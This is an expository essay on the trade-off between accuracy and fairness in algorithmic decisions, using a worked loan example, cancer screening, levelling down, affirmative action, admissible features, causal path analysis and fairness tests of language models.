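Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A model that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate but misses all ten cancers. Another model detects nine of them and raises 50 false alarms, so it is 94.9% accurate. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed cancer as 100, the first model's errors do 1,000 units of harm and the second's do 150. Wu and colleagues also use cancer screening as a case where a false negative is more than ten times as bad as a false positive. At a ratio of ten to one, doctors should investigate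 anyone whose chance of cancer is above 1 in 11, whereas to maximise accuracy they would investigate only patients whose chance is above one half. False alarms also do harm, since they can lead to anxiety and unnecessary biopsies.

Whether a fairness constraint causes more missed cancers depends on what it equalises and how. Suppose a screening model misses 10% of cancers in one group and 30% in another, and the cut-off for flagging a patient is well below a 50% estimated risk of cancer in both groups. The hospital can lower the second group's cut-off until the model misses 10% there too. Each newly flagged patient is more likely to be healthy than ill, so accuracy falls, but the hospital finds more cancers. It could instead equalise the rates by missing more cancers in the first group, which is the result the computer scientists fear. Their fear is also justified in Cofone's melanoma example,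 where the constraint equalises rates of diagnosis.

Treatment decisions also have delayed effects. In the medical version of their model, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that an ineffective treatment leaves a patient no worse off, while an untreated illness progresses. Under those assumptions, treating more people in a disadvantaged group cannot harm them the way extra loans can harm borrowers. The assumptions suit a safe and plentiful drug, but not chemotherapy, which can injure patients it fails to cure, or a transplant, where treating one patient means that another goes without.

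## Equality between groups as the measure of fairness

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all score a model by the gap between the groups' rates, with zero as the best score. Fairness then depends only on how the groups compare, so a lender that approves 80% of each group, one that approves 60% of each and one that refuses everyone all score perfectly. A gap of a given size also counts as equally bad whichever group it favours and whatever caused it.

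### Two ways to reach equal approval rates

In the first section, the lender reached demographic parity by approving 40 more low-band applicants in B. It could instead refuse 160 of the 240 middle-band applicants in A, which would lower A's approval rate to 60%, the same as B's. Of those 160 people, 96 would have repaid, and refusing them would benefit nobody in B.

| | Approve the top two bands | Also approve 40 low-band applicants in B | Refuse 160 middle-band applicants in A |
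|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.3% | 75.9% | 75.1% |
| Approval rate in A and B | 80% and 60% | 80% and 80% | 60% and 60% |
| Repayers approved in A and B | 94.0% and 84.5% | 94.0% and 92.2% | 76.1% and 84.5% |
| Added cost if both errors cost 1 | – | 24 | 32 |
| Added cost if a false approval costs 1.4 | – | 36.8 | 6.4 |

If the lender counts every error equally, reaching parity by approving more people in B adds less error than refusing people in A. If a false approval instead counts 1.4 times as much as a false denial, the cut-off rises from 50% to 58.3%. This is still below the middle band's 60%, so without a fairness constraint the lender makes the same decisions as before. But refusing a middle-band applicant now adds only 0.04 to the weighted error on average, while approving a low-band applicant adds 0.92. To reach parity with the least weighted error, the lender now refuses 160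 people in A.

The two routes cost the same when a false approval costs about 1.08 times as much as a false denial. A lender could easily change which route is cheaper by revising its estimate of what a default costs, without considering fairness.

The refusals also reverse the gap in equal opportunity, so repayers in A are now less likely to get a loan than repayers in the other group. A researcher who reports only the gap in approval rates would record both routes as perfectly fair.

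Counting the refusals as a harm assumes that a loan is good for the person who gets it. By the credit-score measure that Liu and colleagues used, refusing these 160 people would raise A's average score by 3 points, but it would also deny 96 of them loans they wanted and would have repaid.

### Equality and its rivals

Theories of distributive justice include several alternatives to equality, which rank the lender's three rules differently. This table uses a group's approval rate as a measure of how well off the group is.

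| Idea of fairness | What matters | Ranking of the three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | The size of the gap | The two parity rules tie for best |
| Priority to the worst-off | Benefits, which count for more the worse off the recipient is | Approving more people in B is best, refusing people in A is worst |
| Guaranteed minimum | Whether each group reaches a set level | With a minimum of 70%, only approving more people in B passes; with 60%, all three pass |
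| Proportional treatment | Whether differences in treatment match relevant differences between people | The original rule is best, because the same chance of repaying leads to the same decision |
| Repair | Whether the decision helps to make good a past wrong | Depends on why B's applicants have lower scores |

Under maximin, a stricter version of priority, all that matters is how the worst-off group fares, and any inequality that benefits that group is acceptable. A property tax that takes the same share of every home's value is based on proportional treatment.

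The ranking also depends on how one measures benefit. If one uses credit scores, approving 40 more people in B leaves the group worse off on average, so giving priority to the worst-off would be a reason not to approve them.

There are good reasons to care about equality too. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe philosophers who think it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, at least when they are not to blame. Others object to inequality's effects on society, such as arrogance among the better off and servility among the worse off. These arguments are mainly about people's wealth and standing, and applying them to a gap between two groups' error rates requires a further argument. Such a gap is also easy to calculate, and people can agree on its size without agreeing on how much good a loan does. Mittelstadt and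 colleagues accept gaps as a warning that a system may be harming one group, but they object to using them to choose a model.

### The case against levelling down

Refusing the 160 applicants in A is levelling down, or reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off while nobody gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that fairness methods often do this because researchers measure only the gaps between groups, a habit they call "strict egalitarianism by default". They think the habit results from mathematical convenience and that few researchers hold strict egalitarian views.

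Their explanation starts from the fact that a parity measure does not fix the rate the groups should share. Developers settle this by choosing the most accurate model that meets the constraint. The cheapest decisions to change are the ones the model is least sure about, and both groups contain some of these. The most accurate solution therefore tends to raise the disadvantaged group's rate and lower the advantaged group's. (The loan example has only three bands, so there the cheapest solution changes one group or the other.)

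Philosophers have long debated whether levelling down could improve anything. A city that abolished public housing would give everyone equal access to it, and a strict egalitarian has to regard that as an improvement. Critics reply that an outcome cannot be better if it is better for nobody. Most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that abolishing public housing is better in one respect but worse overall. A lender that measures fairness only by the gap between groups has no way to record that the outcome is worse overall.

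Levelling down can also insult the people it is supposed to treat equally. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The closure gave Black and white residents equal access without giving Black residents a public pool to swim in.

Mittelstadt and colleagues describe cases in which levelling down might be justified. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the legality of same-sex marriage there was disputed, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support for their cause. A college that spends lavishly on men's sport may be unable to match that spending for women, and would then have to cut the men's budget to treat men and women equally.

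They argue that the second justification rarely applies to a classifier, because lowering one group's results usually frees nothing for the other. That depends on whether favourable decisions are scarce. If the lender had money for only 100 loans, each loan it moved from A to B would help someone in B. The case for this redistribution would depend on who needed or deserved the loan more.

Their alternative is a "minimum rate constraint", which requires every group to reach a set rate of approvals or of correctly identified cases. Refusing people in A would bring the lender no closer to meeting this requirement. With a minimum approval rate of 80%, the lender would have to approve the 40 extra applicants in B, and with a minimum of 70% it would have to approve 20 of them.

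Mittelstadt and colleagues tested the idea on a model that uses census data to predict who has a high income. Raising women's rate of positive predictions to the men's level, without lowering the men's, reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. Raising women's rate only to the level it reached under ordinary parity reduced accuracy less, but left a gap between women's and men's rates.

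A minimum rate prevents levelling down, but it does not guarantee that the extra approvals help anyone. Of the 40 additional borrowers in B, 32 default. Choosing the minimum is also as much a value judgement as choosing a gap of zero.

### Levelling down in practice

A method can narrow a gap by making a model worse. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of replacing some predictions with a coin toss. If the lender decided half of its applications by coin toss, the gap in approval rates among repayers would halve, from 9.6 points to 4.8. But the share of repayers it approved would fall to 72.0% in A and 67.2% in B.

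In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found something similar in real image classifiers. They trained neural networks to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses in CelebA, a large set of face photographs, and compared the results for people labelled male with those for everyone else. Every existing fairness method they tested lowered accuracy for both groups, including the one already worse off, and the gap narrowed because the better-off group lost more.

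They attribute this to how large networks learn. Such a network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so both groups have error rates near zero on those images, which already meets a requirement of equal error rates. The gap appears only on new images, because the network generalises better to one group than to the other. Most methods did not measure the gap on held-out images during training, so they could not shift errors from one group to the other.

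Zietlow and colleagues then added synthetic training images. With 10,000 original images, this raised accuracy for the worse-off group from 85.68% to 85.93%, averaged over 32 attributes. The gap in true positive rates between the groups widened from 23.2 points to 25.0, so a researcher who looked only at the gap would have rejected the model that was more accurate for the worse-off group. But the gain in accuracy was small, and in a related test their approach lowered true positive rates while raising accuracy, so someone who cares most about missed positives might prefer the original model.

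The pattern differs for the kind of data a lender uses. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied eight fairness methods to 32 tasks based on records of income, credit, reoffending, bank deposits and health care. In these 256 tests, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions rose significantly in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%.

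Chen and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum trade-off and contrast it with levelling down. But these tasks do not limit the number of favourable decisions, so the advantaged group's losses may not have been necessary for the other group's gains, and their follow-up experiment suggests that the losses were unnecessary. When they applied the best recent method only to the disadvantaged group, that group's results improved, the advantaged group kept its existing rates, and overall accuracy was similar to when the method was applied to everyone. The losses were therefore levelling down in the sense that Mittelstadt and colleagues object to, even though one group did gain. Applying the method to only one group would not avoid such losses if there were a fixed number of loans or hospital places.

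Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to make the audience that sees each housing advertisement more closely match the eligible audience by race and sex. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with Meta's system switched on for only one advertisement in each pair.

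The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 comparisons by race, it reduced the mismatch from above 10% to below 10%. But the advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for a hair-product advertisement, both groups saw it less. Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method that splits the advertiser's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at lower cost, so equality did not require the loss. (The advertisements in each pair went to different audiences, to stop them competing, which adds some uncertainty to the comparison.)

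Whether two groups count as equal also depends on what is measured. The settlement's measure compares the number of times an advertisement appears, not the number of people who see it. Imana and colleagues point out that showing a job advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality.

### Affirmative action and repair

Cooper and Abrams make a different objection, which is that fairness sometimes requires inequality. Their example is affirmative action, a policy of increasing the share of students or employees from historically marginalised groups. Opponents compare applicants' test scores and grades directly, and call any departure from this "reverse discrimination". Supporters reply that treating people identically can perpetuate the effects of past inequality. Cooper and Abrams conclude that measures based on strict equality cannot accommodate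 attempts to correct past wrongs.

The conclusion is too broad because it does not distinguish equal treatment of individuals from equal results for groups. Comparing applicants point for point treats them equally, as does the lender's single cut-off. In the loan example, demographic parity conflicts with equal treatment because the lender has to approve people in B with a 20% chance of repaying while refusing people in A with the same chance. A parity measure can therefore require something very close to affirmative action.

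Cooper and Abrams are right that a parity measure cannot represent repair that goes beyond parity. If a lender had wrongly refused applicants from group B for decades, someone might think it should now approve a larger share of B than of A. Under a parity measure, that gap would be as unfair as the reverse. The measure also leaves out compensation and cheaper loans, which might do more good than approving people who are likely to default.

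The two main arguments for affirmative action also have different implications for accuracy. If test scores understate the ability of disadvantaged applicants, adjusting the scores can make admissions more accurate. If the scores correctly reflect the effects of worse schooling, the argument is that affirmative action makes up for that disadvantage or that a more diverse university has benefits. In that case, the students admitted may do less well on whatever outcome the university is trying to predict.

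US law has changed since Cooper and Abrams wrote in 2021. In June 2023, the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) see the case as part of a legal shift towards ignoring group differences, but say it does not necessarily prohibit algorithms that take such differences into account. The ruling limits what universities may do but does not settle whether affirmative action is fair.

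### What unequal error rates reveal

Philosophers and legal scholars also disagree about whether unequal error rates are a sign of unfairness. Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that they can be. She focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives because it reflects how a decision-maker weighs the harm of one error against the harm of the other. If the ratio differs between groups, the decision-maker may be giving one group's interests less weight. Hellman treats this as a reason for suspicion, not as proof.

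In the loan example, the lender makes 136 false approvals and 32 false denials in group A, a ratio of about 4.3 to 1. In group B it makes 33 and 16, or about 2.1 to 1. Its mistakes therefore favour the applicant more often in group A than in group B, even though it uses the same cut-off for everyone and weighs the two errors identically.

The difference comes from how risk is spread within each group. A hypothetical group C illustrates this without any difference in base rates. It has 800 applicants, with 240 in the high band, 520 in the middle and 40 in the low, and 536 of them repay, as in group A.

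| | Group A | Group C |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the high, middle and low bands | 400, 240, 160 | 240, 520, 40 |
| Base rate | 67% | 67% |
| Repayers approved | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| Defaulters approved | 51.5% | 87.9% |

The lender treats equally risky applicants in A and C the same, but its false positive rates for the two groups differ by 36 points. Most of C's defaulters are in the middle band, just above the cut-off, while almost half of A's are in the low band, where the lender refuses them.

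Equal error rates can also hide unequal treatment. The lender could give A and B the same false positive rate by refusing about 115 of A's middle-band applicants while still approving every applicant in B who is just as likely to repay.

The philosopher Brian Hedden used a thought experiment in 2021 to argue that most group measures are not requirements of fairness. Each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor forecasts each toss from the mark alone. If the people are split between two rooms with different mixes of coins, the error rates will usually differ between the rooms. The predictor has still treated everyone fairly and could not have done better. The example rules out every standard measure Hedden considered, except calibration within groups, as a requirement of fairness.

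Long (2020) similarly argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equality of false positive rates "does not track anything about fairness". If this is right, the conflict between calibration and equal false positive rates is not a conflict between two kinds of fairness.

Hedden's example is a strong objection to treating a gap in error rates as proof of unfairness, but Hellman does not treat it as proof. The example also removes the most common reason for suspicion, because the coins' true chances are known. A lender has to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying from features it selected, which may describe one group better than another. An unequal error ratio is a reason to check those estimates, though they may turn out to be sound.

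Error rates also matter to applicants. In the original example, the lender refuses 15.5% of the applicants in B who would repay and 6.0% of those in A. Someone could think this burden should be more equal even if nobody caused the difference by treating B unfairly. Hedden and Long could reply that the inequality may be unfortunate, or a result of earlier injustice, without making the predictions unfair.

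### Asking the public

If experts cannot agree on a measure of fairness, one option is to ask the people affected by the decisions. Srivastava and colleagues (2019) tested experimentally which mathematical definition of fairness best matched ordinary people's judgements, and demographic parity came closest in both settings. They argue, as quoted by Cooper, that the most appropriate notion of fairness is "the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context".

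Cooper objects that this turns a description of people's opinions into a claim about what is right. People can be unfair, so their opinions may be a poor standard. They also disagree, for example about affirmative action, and an average across everyone surveyed hides that disagreement. Cooper suggests the choice might depend more on the views of the community the decision affects most.

Both objections are sound, but they also apply to Cooper's alternative, because someone still has to decide whose opinion counts. In the loan example, a parity rule could affect people in either group who would repay but are refused loans, and the two groups may want different things. A majority vote would give A four times as much influence as B, while consulting only B would exclude the 96 repayers in A who might lose their loans.

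Surveys are more useful for finding out whether people will accept a rule than for establishing that it is fair. They also need to describe a rule's consequences, because a person who prefers equal approval rates has not necessarily agreed to reach them by refusing 160 people in group A.

### Language models that ignore relevant differences

The assumption that equal treatment is fair has carried over to research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers often test these models by changing the group named in a question and checking whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 such fairness tests and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups.

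Sometimes the difference matters. The compulsory military draft in the United States applies to men but not to women. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them alike. They used two scores:

- **Difference awareness** is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the correct group.
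- **Contextual awareness** takes those correct answers as a share of themselves plus all the cases in which the model wrongly distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike.

The second score is needed because a model could do well on the first by always drawing a distinction. A model that picked the correct group whenever a distinction was called for, but also picked a group whenever it should have treated the groups alike, would score 1 for difference awareness and 0.5 for contextual awareness.

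In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on older fairness tests, scoring between 0.95 and 1, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. One model's answer changed from the correct one, that women were overrepresented in an occupation, to "neither" when the instructions were to be fair. Instructions to notice differences instead led models to draw distinctions where they should not have.

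Newer models still tend to favour equal treatment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, and suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule. They asked each model to decide whether the groups should be treated differently before answering the question. This produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. However, giving a model the correct answer to the first step did not always improve its final answer, so failing to recognise relevant differences is only part of the problem.

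These tests also contain value judgements. The four that Zhang and colleagues used concern what people ought to do, not matters of fact. One question asks whether there should be an effort to increase the number of Black or white Americans who teach in higher education. The answer marked correct is Black Americans, because they are underrepresented, and the answer that neither group needs such an effort is marked wrong. Many opponents of affirmative action would give that answer even though they know the employment figures. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and advise users to choose the tests whose values they share, and not to average the results into a single score.

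## Which facts about a person may be used

Anyone who wants to treat people differently only where they differ in a relevant way has to decide which facts are relevant. An admissible feature is a fact about a person on which a decision may legitimately depend. Developers have to choose the admissible features before they can measure accuracy, because "the most accurate model" means the most accurate one they can build from those features. If the list of admissible features changes, so does the amount of accuracy lost by making the model fair.

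### How the permitted features set the cost

The table applies demographic parity to the original loan example, in which every label is correct.

| Facts the lender may use | Highest accuracy | Highest accuracy with equal approval rates | Cost of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band and group | 78.3% | 75.9% | 2.4 points |
| Band only | 78.3% | 63.9% | 14.4 points |
| Neither | 63.9% | 63.9% | None |

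A lender that is not allowed to use group membership cannot approve 40 extra low-band applicants in B without approving the same share of A's low band. If it approves shares h, m and l of the high, middle and low bands, the two groups have equal approval rates only when 0.25h = 0.05m + 0.2l. The most accurate rule that meets this condition approves all 1,000 applicants.

The figure of 2.4 points therefore depends on an earlier judgement that the lender may sort people by group. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MS&E 125 course, explains that US credit law bars credit-scoring models from using protected attributes such as race as inputs. An American lender with only these bands to go on would therefore face the larger loss.

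Some methods try to avoid the problem by using group membership during training but leaving it out of the finished model. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018) argues that these methods generally give a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than the best available method. If other features partly reveal a person's group, these methods also indirectly treat people differently by group, and they discriminate among members of the same group.

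### Four grounds for excluding a feature

People usually object to a feature because it identifies a protected group, is a proxy for one, is outside the person's control, or is irrelevant or intrusive. The table shows which of these objections apply to four facts that a court or lender might want to use.

| Ground | Zip code (US postal code) | Prior arrests | A relative's criminal record | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
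| Names a protected group | No | No | No | Yes, under some US laws |
| Stands in for one | Yes, where neighbourhoods are segregated | Partly, if police arrest one group more readily | Partly, for the same reason | Not needed, since it names one |
| Outside the person's control | Partly, since moving costs money | Partly, since police also decide whom to arrest | Yes | Yes |
| Irrelevant or intrusive | Depends on the decision | Relevant to bail, less clearly to a loan | Exposes someone else's past | Often relevant, rarely intrusive |

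Almost every useful feature correlates with group membership to some extent. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that it is hard to find legitimate features that do not correlate with race. The bands in the loan example also correlate with group: 89% of high-band applicants belong to A, compared with 67% of low-band applicants. Excluding everything that correlates with group would leave the lender with no features to use.

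A narrower test is whether the feature predicts the outcome among members of the same group. The bands pass because high-band applicants repay more often than low-band applicants in both A and B. A zip code would fail if it predicted repayment only by revealing an applicant's race. Prior arrests could pass and still mislead a court if the same number of arrests reflects different conduct in different groups.

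The objection about control draws on luck egalitarianism, the view that people should answer for their choices but not for unchosen circumstances. This objection is a strong reason to ignore a relative's criminal record when deciding whether to jail someone. But it would exclude too much if applied to every decision, since nobody chooses their age or most of their illnesses, and a doctor who ignored both would harm patients. Control seems to matter more when a decision punishes people than when it offers them help. Age also differs from race because everyone who lives long enough passes through each age, so a rule that favours one age may even out over a lifetime, although that does little for a defendant jailed at 19.

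A feature that does not improve prediction can be left out without loss. The choice is harder when a feature predicts well but reveals something private. The COMPAS questionnaire, for example, covers whether a defendant used hard drugs as a juvenile. Someone who values privacy can accept a loss of accuracy from dropping that question without disputing that the answer predicts crime.

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans whether it is fair to use each of ten kinds of information from COMPAS in bail decisions. The figures below come from 196 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and leave out neutral answers. The other 380 respondents, who resembled the US population more closely, ranked the features similarly but agreed with each other less.

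| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and home | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
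| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Respondents also rated each feature on eight properties, including relevance, reliability, privacy and whether a person can change it by choice. A single formula based on these ratings correctly predicted whether a respondent would call a feature fair in about 87% of cases. Each extra point for relevance on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" answer by 2.47, compared with 1.18 for a person's control over the feature. The two properties concerning discrimination, whether using the feature harms protected groups and whether belonging to such a group causes the feature, had no significant effect once the formula included the others.

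Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people weigh the properties similarly and disagree mainly about the facts, especially about what causes what. If so, better evidence might settle many disputes over features. But respondents rated whether information was "relevant for making this decision", which can mean either that it predicts the outcome or that it ought to count. People who already think a feature is unfair may call it irrelevant for that reason. The formula would then partly be predicting their fairness judgements from those same judgements, expressed as ratings of relevance.

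### Who decides what is legitimate

Conditional statistical parity builds a list of admissible features into a fairness measure. It requires equal rates of favourable decisions among people who are alike in the factors considered legitimate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write it as

E[d(X) | ℓ(X), g(X)] = E[d(X) | ℓ(X)]

where d(X) is the decision, g(X) is the person's group and ℓ(X) is the set of legitimate factors. For bail, ℓ might be the number of prior convictions. Black and white defendants with the same number would then face the same detention rate.

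The choice of ℓ can remove the accuracy loss from the fairness requirement or restore it in full. If the lender's bands are legitimate, its original rule already satisfies the requirement, because it approves everyone in the top two bands regardless of group. If no factor is legitimate, the requirement becomes demographic parity and lowers accuracy by 2.4 points.

Now suppose income separates the high band from the others, while years in the present job separate the middle band from the low one, and only income is legitimate. Outside the high band, the lender approves 60% of applicants in A and 47% in B. Equalising these rates with the smallest loss of accuracy means refusing about 53 middle-band applicants in A, which lowers accuracy by 1.1 points and helps nobody in B.

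The definition does not specify who decides whether a factor is "considered legitimate". A lender that decides for itself can list every feature it already uses, although a court may later ask it to justify them. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) describes a case in which judges had to decide. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that COMPAS took his gender into account. In 2016 the state's supreme court held that this did not violate his right to due process, because the purpose was to make predictions more accurate. It did not rule on whether the practice violated his right to equal protection. Accuracy alone cannot justify using a feature, since it would justify using any predictive feature, including a brother's criminal record.

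### Fair and unfair causal paths

A feature can be legitimate in some respects and not in others. Education may affect pay because it makes people better at their jobs, but women may also have less of it because of discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, therefore judge the routes by which a protected attribute is connected to an outcome. With sex as the attribute and pay as the outcome, there are three:

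- The direct path runs from sex to pay while education, experience and everything else stay the same.
- The indirect path runs through things that sex affects, such as education or the kind of work a person does. These are called mediators.
- The spurious path runs through things that are associated with sex but not caused by it, such as age in a workforce where the men happen to be older.

Let Y(x) be the outcome a person would have if the attribute were set to x, and W(x) the mediators they would then have. The three effects are

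direct = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]
indirect = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] − E[Y(x₁)]
spurious(x) = E[Y | X = x] − E[Y(x)]

The average gap between the groups equals direct − indirect + spurious(x₁) − spurious(x₀). The indirect effect has a minus sign because it measures a change from x₁ back to x₀.

The method then puts a price on each path:

1. Choose a set of unfair paths.
2. Find the most accurate predictor that has no effect along those paths and keeps the actual effect along all the others.
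3. Add another path to the set and record how much the expected loss rises. This is the path's excess loss.
4. Repeat for all six orders in which the three paths can be removed, because the order affects the result, and take the average.
5. Divide the average change in the gap by the average excess loss. The result is the causal fairness/utility ratio, which gives the disparity removed per unit of accuracy lost.

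Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with a linear example that has no spurious path:

W = βX + noise
Y = αX + γW + noise

X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The direct effect is α, the indirect effect is βγ, and the noise in W has variance σ². A predictor with no direct effect uses only γW. A predictor with neither effect can use neither X nor W.

Their figure for the total excess loss needs correcting. The predictor with neither effect predicts zero for everyone, so its squared error is the average of Y². Expanding that square gives

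(α² + γ²β² + 2αγβ)/2 + γ²σ²

plus the unavoidable noise in Y. The published formula has αγβ in place of 2αγβ, because the derivation treats X and W as independent even though W depends on X. The example also has no intercept, the constant that lets a predictor start from the average instead of zero. With an intercept, the excess loss is α²/4 for the direct path and (γ²β² + 2αγβ)/4 + γ²σ² for the indirect path, if the direct path is removed first.

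Suppose men earn £4,000 more than women with the same experience, and each year of experience adds £3,000 to pay for both sexes. Men have two more years of experience on average, and the standard deviation within each sex is two years. The average gap in pay is then £10,000, of which £4,000 is direct and £6,000 is indirect, through experience. The table gives the excess loss in squared thousands of pounds.

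| | Direct path | Indirect path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 8 | 66 | 74 |
| With the correct cross term | 8 | 78 | 86 |
| With an intercept as well | 4 | 57 | 61 |

In the corrected version, removing the direct path narrows the gap by £1,000 per unit of loss, and removing the indirect path by about £105. The corrections change the sizes of these effects but not their order. These figures don't establish whether the indirect path is unfair. An employer who thinks experience is a fair basis for pay will report that fairness adds 4 units of loss, while one who thinks women have less experience because of unfair treatment will report 61, even if they agree on all the data.

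Removing the effect along the indirect path reduces accuracy so much partly because the method discards experience entirely, including differences among women and among men. An employer could instead compare each person's experience with the average for their sex. That would also close the average gap, and accuracy would fall by 25 units instead of 61. But the prediction would then depend directly on sex, so it would fail the test for the direct path. Equalizing average pay and removing the effect along each path are different aims, and the loss of accuracy depends on which one the employer chooses.

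Plečko and Bareinboim found that removing effects generally made predictions worse in the data they analysed. For salaries in 2018 US census data, removing the indirect path produced the largest excess loss, while removing the direct path gave the best ratio of fairness gain to excess loss. On the COMPAS data, removing the indirect path, which runs through prior offences and the severity of the charge, lowered AUC by about 12% and reduced the racial gap by 5%. Removing the spurious path, through age and sex, lowered AUC by 6% and reduced the gap by 3%. Removing the direct path had a negligible effect on AUC. Their illustration ends with a team proposing to remove the direct and spurious paths but keep the indirect one. Someone who thinks biased policing has inflated Black defendants' records would remove the indirect path too.

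They conclude that fairness and utility are "almost always in tension". This largely restates the theorem about constraints in causal terms. The unconstrained model is the most accurate one for the recorded outcomes, so a model with all three effects removed cannot beat it and will usually do worse. The experiments show how much accuracy is lost on those records, but if the records are biased, some of the loss is in accuracy at predicting the bias. Rodolfa and colleagues measured negligible trade-offs, which is compatible with this finding because they equalised recall and did not remove causal effects.

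Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, raise two objections to causal definitions in general. Talking about the effect of race requires imagining the same person with a different race, and it is hard to say precisely what that means. Some causal definitions are also so strict that the only permissible algorithm often makes the same decision for everyone, as the predictor with neither effect does in the pay example. A further difficulty is that someone has to draw the causal diagram, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found the least agreement on causal questions.

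### Group-blind and group-aware models

A simpler policy is to leave the protected attribute out and let the model use everything else. The best case for this is the loan example with biased records, where 14 repayers in B's middle band appear as defaulters. A group-blind lender pools the two groups' middle bands and still approves B's applicants. A group-aware lender refuses them because their recorded repayment rate is only 40%, and it loses 1.4 points of true accuracy.

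Pooling helps because A's correct labels outnumber B's wrong ones. The group-aware lender starts refusing B's middle band after more than 7 wrong labels, while the group-blind lender does so only after more than 31. This advantage exists only if the labels are wrong. If B's middle-band applicants repaid only 40% of the time, the same records would be correct, and the group-blind lender would make 14 more mistakes than the group-aware one.

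Blindness also doesn't stop a model from using group membership indirectly. In a simulation by Stanford MS&E 125, the outcome depends on a person's ability to repay and slightly on their group, while a third feature, such as zip code, reflects both. A model that used all three predicted a gap of 10.5 percentage points between the groups' outcomes, while one that used only the third feature predicted a gap of 14.7 points, because it treated part of the difference between neighbourhoods as a difference in ability.

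That comparison removes both ability and group from the model. Removing only group would have shrunk the gap to roughly 4 points. Removing group can therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on which other facts the model uses.

Some reasons for blindness also do not depend on its effects in a particular dataset. Many people think it wrong to decide how to treat someone based on what others of the same race have done. A rule against using race is easy to check, and relaxing it could make deliberate discrimination easier to hide, a danger that Nyarko and colleagues acknowledge. But a blind model can harm the group it is supposed to protect. According to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, risk tools that ignore gender tend to overestimate women's risk of reoffending, so courts that rely on them may jail women who are much less dangerous than their scores suggest.

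### Race in medical prediction

Medicine has a similar dispute. A standard estimate of kidney function used to include a correction for race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) recounts that the correction raised Black patients' results by about 16%, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. This made their kidneys appear healthier, which delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) describes a more general worry that using race as a predictor makes a social category look like a biological one.

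Diabetes screening is the leading example on the other side. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used survey data on about 18,000 Americans to predict diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. They assumed screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. The race-blind model estimates a risk of 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, but the true rate among such patients is close to 2%. For a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, it estimates 1.9%, but the true rate is 1.3%. Relying on the race-blind model would mean not screening nearly 14% of Asian patients who would benefit, and needlessly screening about 9% of white patients.

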